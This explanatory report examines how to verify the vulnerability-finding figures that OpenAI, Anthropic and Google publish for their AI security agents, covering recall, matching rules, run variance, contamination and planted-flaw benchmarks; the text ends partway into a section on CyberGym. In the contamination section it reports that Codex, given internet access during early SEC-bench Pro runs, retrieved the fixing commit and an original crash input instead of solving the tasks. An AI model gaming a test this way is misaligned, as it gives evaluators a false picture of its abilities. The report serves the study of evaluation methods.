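# Checking the performance claims AI developers make for their vulnerability-hunting agents

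## The agents and the figures their developers publish

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit. Most bugs are only a nuisance, such as a window that freezes or a total that comes out wrong. *Stronger with every update* (2026), by Google's Chrome security team, describes how attackers use the more serious ones to build an exploit, which lets them read private data on somebody's computer or control the machine without its owner knowing. The mistake can be very small. Anthropic's public disclosure dashboard (2026) lists one in NSS, the library Firefox uses for encrypted connections. The code had room for 22 protocol extensions but there were 23, so the last one spilled over into the neighbouring memory.

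Security researchers have long looked for mistakes like this by reading code and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge quantities of malformed input until something crashes. A more recent method is the vulnerability-hunting agent, a language model with tools that reads source code, looks for security flaws, tries to confirm them and often proposes fixes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run such agents and publish figures about them, such as 92% of vulnerabilities found, 629 flaws patched or 72 fixes accepted. These figures measure different things, so anyone who wants to check one first has to know what was counted.

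### How the agents work

OpenAI announced Aardvark, an agent that runs on its GPT-5 model, in October 2025. According to *Introducing Aardvark*, the agent first reads a whole repository (a project's source code and its history) and writes a threat model, which describes what the software has to protect, whom it trusts and where an attacker could get in. A flaw in the code that decodes images, for example, matters much more if strangers can upload images.

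The next stage is commit scanning, in which Aardvark inspects each new commit (one recorded change to the code) against the rest of the repository and the threat model. OpenAI found in its own testing that around 1.2% of commits introduce a bug. When a customer first connects a repository, the agent also searches its history for existing flaws.

At this point the agent has only a candidate, a possible vulnerability that nobody has checked yet. In the validation stage, it tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash does no harm, and records the steps it took. This stage is meant to weed out false positives, which are reports of vulnerabilities that don't exist. In the patching stage, OpenAI's coding agent Codex writes a fix, Aardvark scans the fix for problems, and a person decides whether to apply it.

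On 6 March 2026 OpenAI changed Aardvark's name to Codex Security and began opening it to ChatGPT's Pro, Enterprise, Business and Edu customers. The stages stayed much the same, but OpenAI said in the launch announcement that users could edit the threat model, and that the sandbox check happens "where possible", with deeper checks for customers who set up an environment suited to their project. OpenAI now offers the product as a cloud service, a plugin, a command-line tool and a kit for building scans into other applications. It also keeps changing the models it offers for the work, and announced the most recent, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, on 5 November 2026.

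Anthropic's figures come more from a campaign than from a product. Under the names Project Glasswing and OSS Scanner, the company uses its Claude models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software. The models include an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic has let only some outsiders use. SecurityWeek reported that roughly 50 organisations, including Google, had access to Mythos, and that Mozilla had found over 270 Firefox vulnerabilities with its help.

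Google has two agents, Big Sleep and CodeMender. Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, introduced Big Sleep in November 2024 to look for unknown flaws. Google Cloud says Big Sleep and the company's threat intelligence group identified a critical flaw in the database software SQLite that attackers already knew about and were about to use. Google originally built CodeMender to fix flaws. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes an agent that uses a debugger, fuzzers and other program-analysis tools to trace a flaw to its cause. A second model then compares the old code with the new to catch anything the patch has broken.

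CodeMender has since begun to find vulnerabilities as well as fix them. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) describes a version for Google's cloud customers that scans code, builds a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and then writes and tests the patch. A week later, *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) announced that CodeMender now also writes patches for flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. Because CodeMender only patches those flaws, a fix by CodeMender does not necessarily mean that it found the vulnerability.

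### The path of a finding

There are several steps between a model flagging a possible vulnerability and a program becoming safer, and findings drop out at most of them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot in which thousands of raw AI findings were reduced to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Anthropic's dashboard gives the fullest public count of findings at each step, so its figures for 2 November 2026 are a good illustration of the process.

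The count starts with 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to do the triage, which means checking whether a finding is real, new and serious before acting on it. The firms had reviewed 6,376 findings, equal to about 17% of the number of candidates. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step of the process.

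The firms confirmed 6,009 of the findings they reviewed, or 94.2%. The confirmed findings include duplicates (findings that describe a flaw already on record) and real bugs that the project is unlikely to fix. Anthropic calls this percentage the true positive rate. It measures precision, the share of an agent's reports that are correct, which is easily confused with recall, the share of the vulnerabilities in a body of code that the agent finds. An agent that reported one real flaw and missed ninety-nine would have perfect precision and a recall of 1%. Developers can calculate precision by checking only the reports, but to calculate recall they need to know what the agent missed, which nobody knows for ordinary software. They therefore measure recall on test repositories whose flaws they treat as known.

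Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, who decide what to fix and release. Only 1,862 of those had come through the outside firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, without the same independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for untriaged findings, and the dashboard has a warning that this group may contain false positives. The reported findings are therefore not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed ones. Anthropic also says it has many confirmed bugs it has not yet reported, for lack of capacity.

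Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports by replying to them, and had released fixes for 629, to Anthropic's knowledge. The dashboard also counts 733 public identifiers, of which 230 are CVEs and 503 are GHSAs. A CVE identifies a disclosed vulnerability and is issued by an organisation authorised to assign one. A GHSA, or GitHub Security Advisory, may cover the same flaw. There are more identifiers than patches because one finding can have both kinds, and because Anthropic counts an identifier whether or not a fix has been released. Some maintainers, though, release a fix and never publish an advisory.

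OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, an undated account of a security sprint on the company's own systems, counts a finding as a validated vulnerability only when there is evidence that it has been reproduced; tracing the flaw through the source code is not enough. Agents tried to reproduce the findings, people spot-checked the triage, and OpenAI reports that 19.5% of findings passed. OpenAI's "validated" therefore refers to a different check from Anthropic's "confirmed", which rests on the judgement of an outside firm rather than a reproduction inside the company.

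*How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) lists the steps that remain after a developer writes a patch: testing, in some cases a review by business partners, delivery to users, and sometimes a further step, such as a restart, before the new code runs. Chrome's security team says the wait for users to restart the browser can be long compared with the day or two it takes to triage and fix a bug, then test and release the patch. Anthropic likewise warns that its count of patches does not guarantee that they are widely installed.

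### The headline claims

Nearly every figure the developers publish counts items at one point on this path. The exception is the 92% for Aardvark, which comes from a test. OpenAI ran the agent on what it calls golden repositories, which contain both known vulnerabilities and seeded ones (flaws inserted on purpose). It reported that Aardvark identified 92% of them, but not how many there were.

OpenAI's later totals are much larger and come from actual use. For the 30 days before the March 2026 launch, it counted findings across more than 1.2 million commits in its beta customers' repositories. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), dated 22 June, reports scans of over 30 million commits in more than 30,000 codebases, and counts fixed findings instead. By August the company was reporting discoveries by a specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window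 Narrows* (2026) credits with finding over 400 vulnerabilities in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system.

Separate figures come from Patch the Planet, a programme in which OpenAI pays security researchers to use its models while working with open-source maintainers. The security firm Trail of Bits, which founded the programme with OpenAI, counts the merged patches. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported 37 after the first week, and the firm's running counter has since reached 472, across 72 codebases.

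Google publishes less. Its vice president of security, Heather Adkins, announced Big Sleep's first batch of twenty vulnerabilities in August 2025, and iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* relayed the list, which included flaws in an image converter and the database Redis. Two months later, Popa and Flynn reported that CodeMender had upstreamed 72 security fixes in six months, meaning that the open-source projects had accepted them into their own code. Neither of Google's July 2026 announcements about CodeMender updates that number. The Chrome team says that Big Sleep and CodeMender, which check new code every day, together stopped over 20 vulnerabilities from reaching production in May 2026. The table omits the team's larger total, 1,072 security bugs fixed in two releases of the browser, because it does not separate the agents' finds from those of fuzzers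 and outside researchers.

| System | Date | Claim | Stage counted | Who counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aardvark | October 2025 | 92% of known and seeded vulnerabilities identified | Test on golden repositories | OpenAI |
| Aardvark | October 2025 | 10 CVEs | Identifier | OpenAI, from CVEs that outside bodies assigned |
| Codex Security | March 2026 | 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings in over 1.2 million commits | Findings the agent surfaced | OpenAI |
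| Codex Security | March 2026 | 14 CVEs | Identifier | OpenAI, from CVEs that outside bodies assigned |
| Codex Security | June 2026 | Over 70,000 findings fixed | Patched | Human reviewers, in totals from OpenAI |
| Codex Security | June 2026 | Over 500,000 findings fixed | Patched | An automatic check, in totals from OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August 2026 | Over 400 kernel vulnerabilities | Found, with disclosure under way | OpenAI |
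| Patch the Planet | Running counter, late 2026 | 2,055 issues, 679 patches written, 472 merged | Reported, then patched | Trail of Bits |
| Claude models | 2 November 2026 | 37,966 findings | Candidate | Anthropic |
| Claude models | 2 November 2026 | 6,376 reviewed, 6,009 confirmed | Reviewed and confirmed | Six outside firms, for Anthropic |
| Claude models | 2 November 2026 | 5,087 findings | Reported | Anthropic |
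| Claude models | 2 November 2026 | 3,635 findings | Acknowledged | Anthropic, from maintainers' replies |
| Claude models | 2 November 2026 | 629 findings | Patched | Anthropic, from maintainers' fixes |
| Claude models | 2 November 2026 | 733 CVEs and GHSAs | Identifier | Anthropic, from published and pending records |
| Big Sleep | August 2025 | 20 vulnerabilities | Reported | Google, as iTnews relayed |
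| CodeMender | October 2025 | 72 security fixes | Patched (upstreamed) | Popa and Flynn, for Google |
| Big Sleep and CodeMender | May 2026 | Over 20 vulnerabilities blocked in Chrome | Found before release | Google |

### What it takes to verify a figure

A figure is verifiable to the extent that someone outside the company could determine whether it is right. To do that, they need the items counted, the rule for counting them, the denominator, and enough access to repeat the test. A figure may meet only some of these conditions.

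When a developer lists its agent's findings, readers can check them one by one. OpenAI's March 2026 announcement lists CVE numbers, which a reader can look up. The claim of 400 kernel vulnerabilities comes without a list or even the name of the operating system. Developers have a good reason to withhold such details, since attackers can use a description of an unfixed flaw. Google also kept the details of Big Sleep's first twenty findings confidential, though Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reported that they would go on a public tracker later.

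Anthropic has tried to work around the problem with hash commitments. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters, called its digest. Changing even a comma changes the digest, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the digest to the text. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes the digest of a document describing it, 7,349 of them by 2 November. It releases the document once the maintainers' time to prepare a fix has run out. Anyone can then recompute the digest and compare it with the published one. A match proves that the document existed in exactly that form when the digest was published, but not that the vulnerability it describes is real.

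A published total depends on what the developer counts as one item. Trail of Bits' 37 merged patches include new tests and security tooling as well as vulnerability fixes. Anthropic's totals for reported and acknowledged findings fell between October and November 2026 because it stopped counting many that it had found to be duplicates of its other findings. OpenAI reports that Codex Security "automatically" determined that half a million findings had been fixed, but it does not describe the check.

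The same count can produce very different rates, depending on what it is divided by. Trail of Bits' 472 merged patches are 70% of the patches its programme has written and 23% of the issues it has reported. OpenAI divided its 792 critical findings by the number of commits scanned, which gives under 0.1%. This rate measures how often the agent reports a critical finding. To work out how often those findings are correct, an outsider would need to know how many of the 792 were real.

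Access is the hardest of these to get. *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had released the code of its command-line tool but restricted the scanner itself. OpenAI's *Codex Security* help page limits the cloud version to certain ChatGPT plans, and the specialised cyber models require further approval. Google reserves CodeMender with its own cyber model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, for a few governments and trusted partners. Even an outsider with an account would need the same model, settings and test repositories as the developer, and might still get a different answer because the models' output varies between runs. Chrome's security team runs its agents over the same code repeatedly for that reason.

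## What recall on known and seeded vulnerabilities measures

Statisticians call the vulnerabilities an agent finds true positives (TP) and the ones it misses false negatives (FN), so the formula for recall is

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

An agent that finds 23 of the 25 vulnerabilities in a repository has a recall of 23/25, or 92%.

The count of misses is only as reliable as the tester's list of flaws. Seeded flaws are easy to list because somebody put them there. Known flaws are only the ones people have already found, and real code usually contains more. Suppose the repository above has another 25 flaws that nobody has noticed, and the agent finds 5 of them. It still scores 92% on the list, but it has found only 28 of the 50 flaws in the code, or 56%. The tester can't calculate the lower number without knowing about the hidden flaws, though researchers can sometimes estimate how many there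 are from the overlap between separate searches.

### The missing details behind the 92%

OpenAI announced Aardvark's 92% in a single sentence, which describes the flaws only as "known and synthetically-introduced vulnerabilities". The announcement leaves out:

- the number of repositories, and the number of vulnerabilities in them
- how many of the vulnerabilities were known and how many were seeded
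- the rule for deciding that a report matched a vulnerability on the list
- the number of times the agent scanned each repository
- the number of false alarms it raised

Some press coverage made the claim stronger. SC Media's *New OpenAI Aardvark agent automates vulnerability management* called the figure "92% accuracy", a term that normally counts false alarms as well as misses. eSecurity Planet's *Aardvark* added that the agent had beaten traditional scanning tools on recall and precision. OpenAI's announcement contains no precision figure or comparison with other tools.

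OpenAI's later announcements don't fill the gaps. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that false positive rates had fallen by more than 50%, without giving the original rates. In June it published benchmark scores for GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a model specialised for security work. The model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, and 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether it can discover and demonstrate vulnerabilities. These scores are for the model, not for Codex Security as a whole. OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*, a later guide to the product, repeats the number of commits scanned but gives no recall figure.

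OpenAI has documented a different recall test much better. *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark for finding, patching and exploiting flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. It has 117 vulnerabilities from 40 audits, most of them from open auditing competitions. OpenAI released the tasks and the grading software, so outsiders can check the details, which they cannot do for the golden repositories. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of the list and concluded that at least four flaws marked as high-severity did not meet the criteria for being exploitable. If OpenZeppelin is right, an agent that reported only real flaws could score at most 113 out of 117, or about 97%.

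### What counts as finding a flaw

A report and an entry on the list may describe the same flaw differently. One might place it in the function that copies too much data, and the other in the function that should have checked the data's length. The tester needs a rule for deciding when they match, and the choice of rule can change recall severalfold.

In *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting*, Kawakoya, Shioji and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 scan code containing 108 known vulnerabilities. They compared its reports with the lines developers had changed to fix each vulnerability.

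| What the report had to point to | Vulnerabilities found, out of 108 | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right file | 57 | 53% |
| The right function | 22 | 20% |
| A place within 30 lines of the fix | 16 | 15% |
| A place within 5 lines of the fix | 11 | 10% |

The agent scanned each version of the code only once, so another run might change all four numbers. But the gap between 53% and 10% comes entirely from the rule, because every row uses the same reports.

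A report can also name the right function but describe the wrong problem. When Kawakoya and colleagues gave the agent written guidance on where to look and what to suspect, it named the right function for 35 vulnerabilities, up from 22, a gain of 12 percentage points. They also had three language models judge whether each report described, at least in part, the same kind of failure as the fix. By that standard, the gain was only 5.3 points.

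Rules based on location can also be too strict. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) points out that developers sometimes fix a flaw by adding a check some distance from the dangerous operation. A report that correctly names the operation may then get no credit because the operation is too far from the changed lines.

People can do the matching by hand. For *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), two authors searched the agents' reports for keywords, such as the vulnerability type or affected file, then read the likely matches more closely. This takes a long time, so other testers automate it. *The History Is the Detector* describes a program that counts a match when a report names the same file and function as the fix. Its results matched earlier human decisions in 59 of 63 cases, and in two of the other four it gave a scanner credit that the human reviewers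 had refused. In EVMbench's detection test, a language model judges the matches, according to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026).

OpenAI could have used any of these methods on the golden repositories. A recall of 92% would be impressive if Aardvark had to identify the cause of each flaw, but much less impressive if it only had to name the right file.

### How many flaws, and of which kind

Readers can infer very little about the size of the test from the 92% figure. If it comes from a single run and OpenAI rounded it to the nearest whole percent, the test included at least 12 vulnerabilities, because 12 is the smallest total for which a score can round to 92% (11 out of 12).

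Size matters because a short list might have given quite a different result if OpenAI had happened to pick other, similar flaws. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a confidence interval. A method for calculating 95% intervals should produce a range that contains the true rate about 95 times in 100. The Wilson interval works well for percentages close to 0 or 100, and for a measured recall p on n flaws its two ends are

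[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p = 0.92, the interval runs from about 75% to 98% for 25 flaws, 85% to 96% for 100, and 90% to 94% for 1,000. So if the test used only 25 flaws, the agent's true recall on flaws of this sort could plausibly be as low as 75%.

*The History Is the Detector* gives an example of how misleading a short list can be. Researchers compared several scanners on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, and at first used nine vulnerabilities as the answer key. Anthropic's open-source scanning harness, running on Claude Opus 4.8, found none of them. The researchers then used the notes for three later releases to extend the key to 64 vulnerabilities, of which the harness had found 15, or 23%. The two results are compatible, since the Wilson interval for zero out of nine is 0% to 30%.

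Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they treat each flaw as an independent draw from one large population, and flaws in a test often come in clusters. The 108 vulnerabilities that Kawakoya and colleagues used came from only 19 projects, and developers had fixed them in 51 commits. An agent that understands one project well may find several flaws there for the same reason, so finding ten flaws in one project can be weaker evidence than finding ten flaws in ten projects.

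A single recall percentage also doesn't show how the agent did on known and seeded flaws separately. Suppose a test has 80 seeded flaws and 20 known ones, and the agent finds 78 of the seeded flaws and 14 of the known ones. Its overall recall is 92%, but it has found only 70% of the flaws that developers made by accident. Because the test has only 20 known flaws, the Wilson interval for that 70% runs from 48% to 85%. With the same overall recall, the agent's recall on known flaws could be anywhere from 60%, if all eight missed flaws were known ones, to 100%, if all eight were seeded. This matters because seeded flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones. OpenAI could remove the ambiguity by publishing a separate recall figure for each kind.

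### One scan or several

Because the models' output varies, one run may catch a flaw that the next misses. If the tester counts a flaw as found when any of several runs reports it, recall goes up. If an agent has a 0.4 chance of finding a flaw in each run, the chance that three independent runs all miss it is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.22, so at least one of them finds it about 78% of the time. If every flaw in a test were like this, the tester could expect to report a recall of 40% from one run or 78% from three for the same agent.

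More runs don't always help this much. An agent that finds the same 40% of flaws every time also averages 40%, and it will still be at 40% after a hundred runs. Real agents fall somewhere in between. *Antaeus* (2026) compares a new system for finding logic flaws with general-purpose agents running on Claude and GPT models, over three runs each. On average, each of those agents recovered a confirmed vulnerability in fewer than 60% of its runs.

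Agents miss some vulnerabilities because they stop too early. OpenAI found in EVMbench that agents sometimes reported a single issue and ended the audit, even though the task was to look through the whole codebase. If another run stops at a different flaw, the two runs together will find more than either did alone.

Other vulnerabilities are missed in every run. *The History Is the Detector* also reports ten scans by its own scanner, BugStone-E2E, of an old version of Pillow, a Python image library. That version contained 21 vulnerabilities that became known later. A typical scan reported one of them (5% recall), and the ten scans together reported four (19%). Further scans would not have found 16 of the 21, because the scanner's early stages, which work the same way in every run, never passed the relevant code to the language model.

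Combining runs also produces more reports to check. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) comes from Snyk, which sells a code scanner, and uses that scanner's findings as the answer key. Several models each searched the same code five times. In 158 cases, a model matched a finding in the key at least once, and in 134 of those it did so in all five runs. The models also made 161 distinct reports that matched nothing in the key, of which only 22 appeared in every run and 80 appeared just once. By these counts, a single run produced about 71 unmatched reports on average, so combining five runs more than doubled the unmatched reports while adding at most 14% to the matched findings. Some of the unmatched reports may be real flaws that Snyk's scanner missed, but someone would still have to check each one.

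A tester who wants the average instead can count every attempt separately. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* calculates the detection rate by dividing the number of successful detections by the product of the number of prompts and the number of plugins tested. If an agent finds a flaw with only one of four prompts, that flaw counts as a quarter of a detection, whereas the combined method would count it as a whole one.

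OpenAI's *Run a deep security scan* recommends a slower scan to Codex Security users who want less variability and a more comprehensive search. According to a copy of the scan's instruction file, *Deep Security Scan*, the agent makes repeated, independent passes over the repository and merges the candidate findings, an approach described there as "higher-recall". OpenAI suggests a standard scan for routine reviews. A customer who runs standard scans would need to know whether the 92% came from one pass or many.

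### Recall ignores false alarms

False alarms don't lower recall, so an agent can raise its score by reporting more. An agent that flags every line of a program has perfect recall, but its output doesn't help anyone locate the flaws. If the program has 100,000 lines and 25 of them contain a flaw, the agent's precision is 0.025%.

Aardvark doesn't work like that, and its sandbox stage is meant to remove false alarms. But less extreme versions of the same trade-off are common, because developers can usually adjust a system's confidence threshold for reporting a vulnerability. *VulnAgent-R2* (2026) gives results for one system at two settings on the public PrimeVul dataset. At the default setting, the system found 37% of the vulnerabilities, and 40% of its reports were correct. At a stricter setting, it found only 21%, but 56% of its reports were correct.

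It would also help to know whether OpenAI measured Aardvark's recall before or after the sandbox check. If it counted candidates before the check, the 92% may include flaws that Aardvark suspected but couldn't confirm, and a customer who looks only at validated findings would see fewer.

False alarms are hard to count on a test repository, because a report that matches nothing on the list of known flaws could be a mistake or a real flaw that the list lacks. OpenAI acknowledges that it has no reliable way to tell these apart in EVMbench. It could still publish the total number of reports, since counting them doesn't require deciding which are correct. An agent that found 92 of 100 listed flaws with 120 reports would leave its users far fewer reports to check than one that needed 5,000.

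### From 92% to "real-world effectiveness"

OpenAI wrote that the test result demonstrated "high recall and real-world effectiveness". High recall on the test is just what the 92% means. The step to real-world effectiveness takes a longer argument, which OpenAI doesn't spell out but which would have to go roughly like this:

1. Aardvark found 92% of the vulnerabilities on OpenAI's list.
2. In each case it described the flaw well enough for a developer to understand and fix it.
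3. The list is long and varied enough that another selection of similar flaws would give a similar result.
4. The flaws on the list are about as hard to find as the ones in customers' code.
5. Customers get the same agent as the one in the test, with the same settings and the same number of runs.
6. The agent doesn't raise so many false alarms that customers stop reading its reports.

Conclusion: Aardvark is effective at finding vulnerabilities in real software.

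OpenAI asserts the first premise and has published no evidence from the test for the others. It could easily support several of them by publishing the matching rule, the length of the list, the settings and the number of runs. These would fit on one page, and OpenAI presumably has them on file. It cites the sandbox as a reason to expect few false alarms but doesn't give a rate.

The premise about difficulty is the hardest to defend because people have already found every known flaw, whereas customers want an agent that finds what people have missed. Seeded flaws may not resemble accidental ones, and the known ones may have been described in the model's training data. Recall can also vary widely between codebases. *The History Is the Detector* describes a comparison on wolfSSL in which OpenAI's Codex security harness found 22 of the 64 flaws, but the comparison used a newer model, and its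 matching rule may differ from OpenAI's.

The announcement offers better evidence of real-world effectiveness elsewhere. OpenAI reported that Aardvark had found meaningful vulnerabilities in the company's own code, as well as flaws in partners' code that appeared only under complex conditions. The ten CVEs came from open-source projects. These finds support the claim that the agent can discover flaws in real software, but they don't show how many it missed there. That number can't be estimated from the 92%, which was measured on different code. By June 2026 OpenAI was more careful, and wrote that "benchmarks are only one part of the story" and that what matters in practice is finding real vulnerabilities and telling them apart from noise.

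If OpenAI's figure is accurate, some configuration of Aardvark found 92% of the known and seeded flaws in a set of repositories the company assembled. That is some evidence of ability, since an agent that recognised only a few crude patterns would probably fail such a test, unless most of the flaws fit those patterns. A test like this can be more useful inside the company. Engineers can run each new version of the agent on the same repositories under the same rules to see whether a change has made it better or worse at finding those flaws, even if they are unlike the ones in customers' code. Outsiders can't make that comparison with a single published score.

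## How benchmark repositories are chosen and built

OpenAI hasn't described how it built the golden repositories behind its 92% figure. Building such a test requires choosing projects and types of flaw, deciding whether to use known flaws or plant new ones, and listing the correct answers. Each decision can change an agent's score, and several public tests are documented well enough to estimate by how much.

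### Which projects and which flaws

In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 344 known flaws in three very large programs: the Linux kernel and the engines that run JavaScript in Chrome (V8) and Firefox (SpiderMonkey). The best agent they tried, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, solved 77% of the Linux tasks but only 48% of those for V8 and 44% for SpiderMonkey. They think this is because a program can call the kernel directly, whereas an attacker can reach most flaws in a JavaScript engine only with a script that puts the engine into an unusual internal state. At these rates, the agent would score about 74% on a test with nine Linux flaws for every V8 flaw, and about 51% if the proportions were reversed.

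Benchmarks also differ in the types of flaw they include. Test builders favour memory errors because a machine can recognise them. They compile the program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks and stops the program with an error report when it accesses memory it shouldn't. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses only flaws that sanitizers can detect, mostly in programs written in C and C++. A test like this can't include a flaw that lets one customer read another's invoices, because that flaw doesn't crash anything. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws that earned their finders a bug bounty, a reward for reporting a vulnerability. These cover nine of the ten categories in the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks in web applications. An agent could easily do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

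Builders must also discard flaws they can't reproduce. Lee and colleagues started with 450 security reports about V8 and kept 103 as tasks, partly because they needed a working demonstration and a linked fix for each. Wang and colleagues dropped flaws whose fixes were explained too vaguely. This is sensible, but the flaws that remain are unusually well documented and may not be typical. Every flaw in CyberGym comes from Google's OSS-Fuzz, so a fuzzer found each one. A customer who already fuzzes their code is probably more interested in the flaws that fuzzers miss.

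### Known flaws and contamination

When developers fix a flaw in open-source software, they publish the new code and often an advisory explaining the flaw. A language model may learn from both during training, a problem called contamination. If a tester then gives it the old code, it may repeat the published answer instead of working it out, and so score higher than it would on code that nobody has examined.

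Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, describe three ways an agent can get a test's answers: it can learn them in training, look them up during the test, or be given them accidentally by the testers' own software. They examined nine set-ups from a public leaderboard for AI agents, none of them about security. They confirmed that the software had leaked test material in four, and couldn't fully rule out any of the three routes in any of the nine.

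Look-ups are the easiest to catch because they leave a record. Codex had internet access in early runs of SEC-bench Pro, and Lee and colleagues found that it had used that access to get the answers. For one Linux flaw, it opened the commit that fixed the problem, and for another, it downloaded the original program that triggers the crash. GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 Linux tasks with internet access and 106 in the final offline runs, while the older GPT-5.4 fell from 105 to 72. Part of the drop is due to stricter grading, which Lee and colleagues also introduced between the two sets of runs.

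It's much harder to tell what a model remembers from training. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 descriptions of bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, and asked it to guess which files the developers had changed, without letting it see the code. At least one of its three guesses was correct for 71% of these bugs, and for 61% of similar bugs from the same projects that weren't in the test. The gap could come from memory or from chance, since with 100 pairs of bugs its 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to +23 points. Even a clear gap wouldn't have proved memory, because people had picked the SWE-bench Verified bugs for their good descriptions, which could also make the files easier to guess.

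A tester can also use only flaws that became public after the model's training ended. Wang and colleagues added 139 recent flaws to CyberGym partly for this reason, and reported no strong effect of contamination on the models they tested in 2025. But such a check goes out of date. The newest flaw in CyberGym became public in April 2025, and Anthropic says Claude Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, so every flaw in the test could have been in that model's training data.

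OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest how much a test's age might matter. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces OpenAI's table, in which the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting known flaws, but 39% on a version dated June to August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, dropped from 78.5% to 11.5%. Penligent, a security vendor, labels the newer version as internal to OpenAI. Either contamination or a harder set of flaws could explain the gap, and outsiders can't check which without seeing the newer tasks.

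### Planting flaws

A tester who plants new flaws avoids the problem of public advisories and knows exactly which flaws were planted, but it is difficult to make them realistic.

Some older test sets make flaws too easy to identify. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of over 80,000 small artificial programs for testing security tools. Many of the file names contain the type of flaw, such as "SQL_Injection", so a language model can get the type right without reading the code. Korda and Evron also cite research in which detectors were on average 10.5% more accurate on synthetic datasets such as Juliet than on real code. Because of these problems, they argue for judging tools by the new flaws they discover. They have an interest in that argument because they are releasing their own tool, but the file names are a real weakness.

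Fuzzing researchers have studied planted flaws for longer. *LAVA* (2016), by Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues, describes a way to add them to real programs automatically. The tool runs a program on a sample input and looks for input bytes that are still in memory but no longer affect what the program does. It then adds code that runs later and accesses the wrong memory if those bytes have a particular value. This can produce thousands of flaws, each with an input that triggers it. But programmers rarely make mistakes that depend on four bytes matching a specific number, and a language model reading the source might notice the odd comparison immediately.

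For *Magma* (2020), Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer collected real flaws that developers had already fixed and put them back into newer versions of the same programs, with extra code to record when an input triggers each one. The flaws are realistic because programmers actually made these mistakes. But testing a language model on them carries a risk of contamination, since the original fixes are still public and may have been in its training data.

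*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2021) is the most direct comparison I know of between planted and natural flaws. Bundt and colleagues ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs, using more than 80 years of processor time.

The programs also contained 50 natural flaws with CVEs. The fuzzers found many of the planted flaws but none of the natural ones. Bundt and colleagues concluded that newer injection tools make flaws that are harder to find than those made by older tools, but still much easier to find than natural ones. One likely reason is that the tools tend to plant flaws close to the code that a program runs on ordinary inputs. A language model searches code very differently from a fuzzer, so this doesn't prove that planted flaws are easier for Aardvark to find, but a developer who uses them should check whether they are.

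### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the largest public test of this kind with planted flaws, the AI Cyber Challenge. Teams built systems that had to find and fix flaws without human help. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out the rules for the final, whose scored round opened in June 2025.

The organisers took real software projects, planted flaws designed to resemble real ones, and kept the choice of projects secret until the round began. In some challenges a system had to search the whole project, and in others it had to find only flaws that a particular change had introduced or exposed. For example, a change to a settings file might expose an existing flaw by switching on the old code that contained it. A flaw counted only if the system could produce an input that crashed the project through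 a harness, a small program that feeds data into part of the code. The organisers tested patches partly by checking that the software still worked.

The rules also address two weaknesses of an ordinary recall test. A system could earn points for a flaw that nobody had planted if it demonstrated the crash, so the organisers settled the final list of flaws after the round, drawing on both the flaws they had planted and those the systems had found. DARPA also applied an accuracy multiplier to each challenge score, so a system that submitted many wrong answers lost some of the points it had earned for right ones.

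The agency announced in August 2025 that the seven finalists had together found 54 of the planted flaws, roughly four-fifths of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The 54 isn't the recall of any one system, and it covers only crashes in C and Java code. But an outside body chose the projects, planted the flaws and scored the results, unlike with OpenAI's golden repositories.

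### How CyberGym works

Developers now often quote scores on CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks from 188 projects. Wang and colleagues built and graded each task roughly like this:

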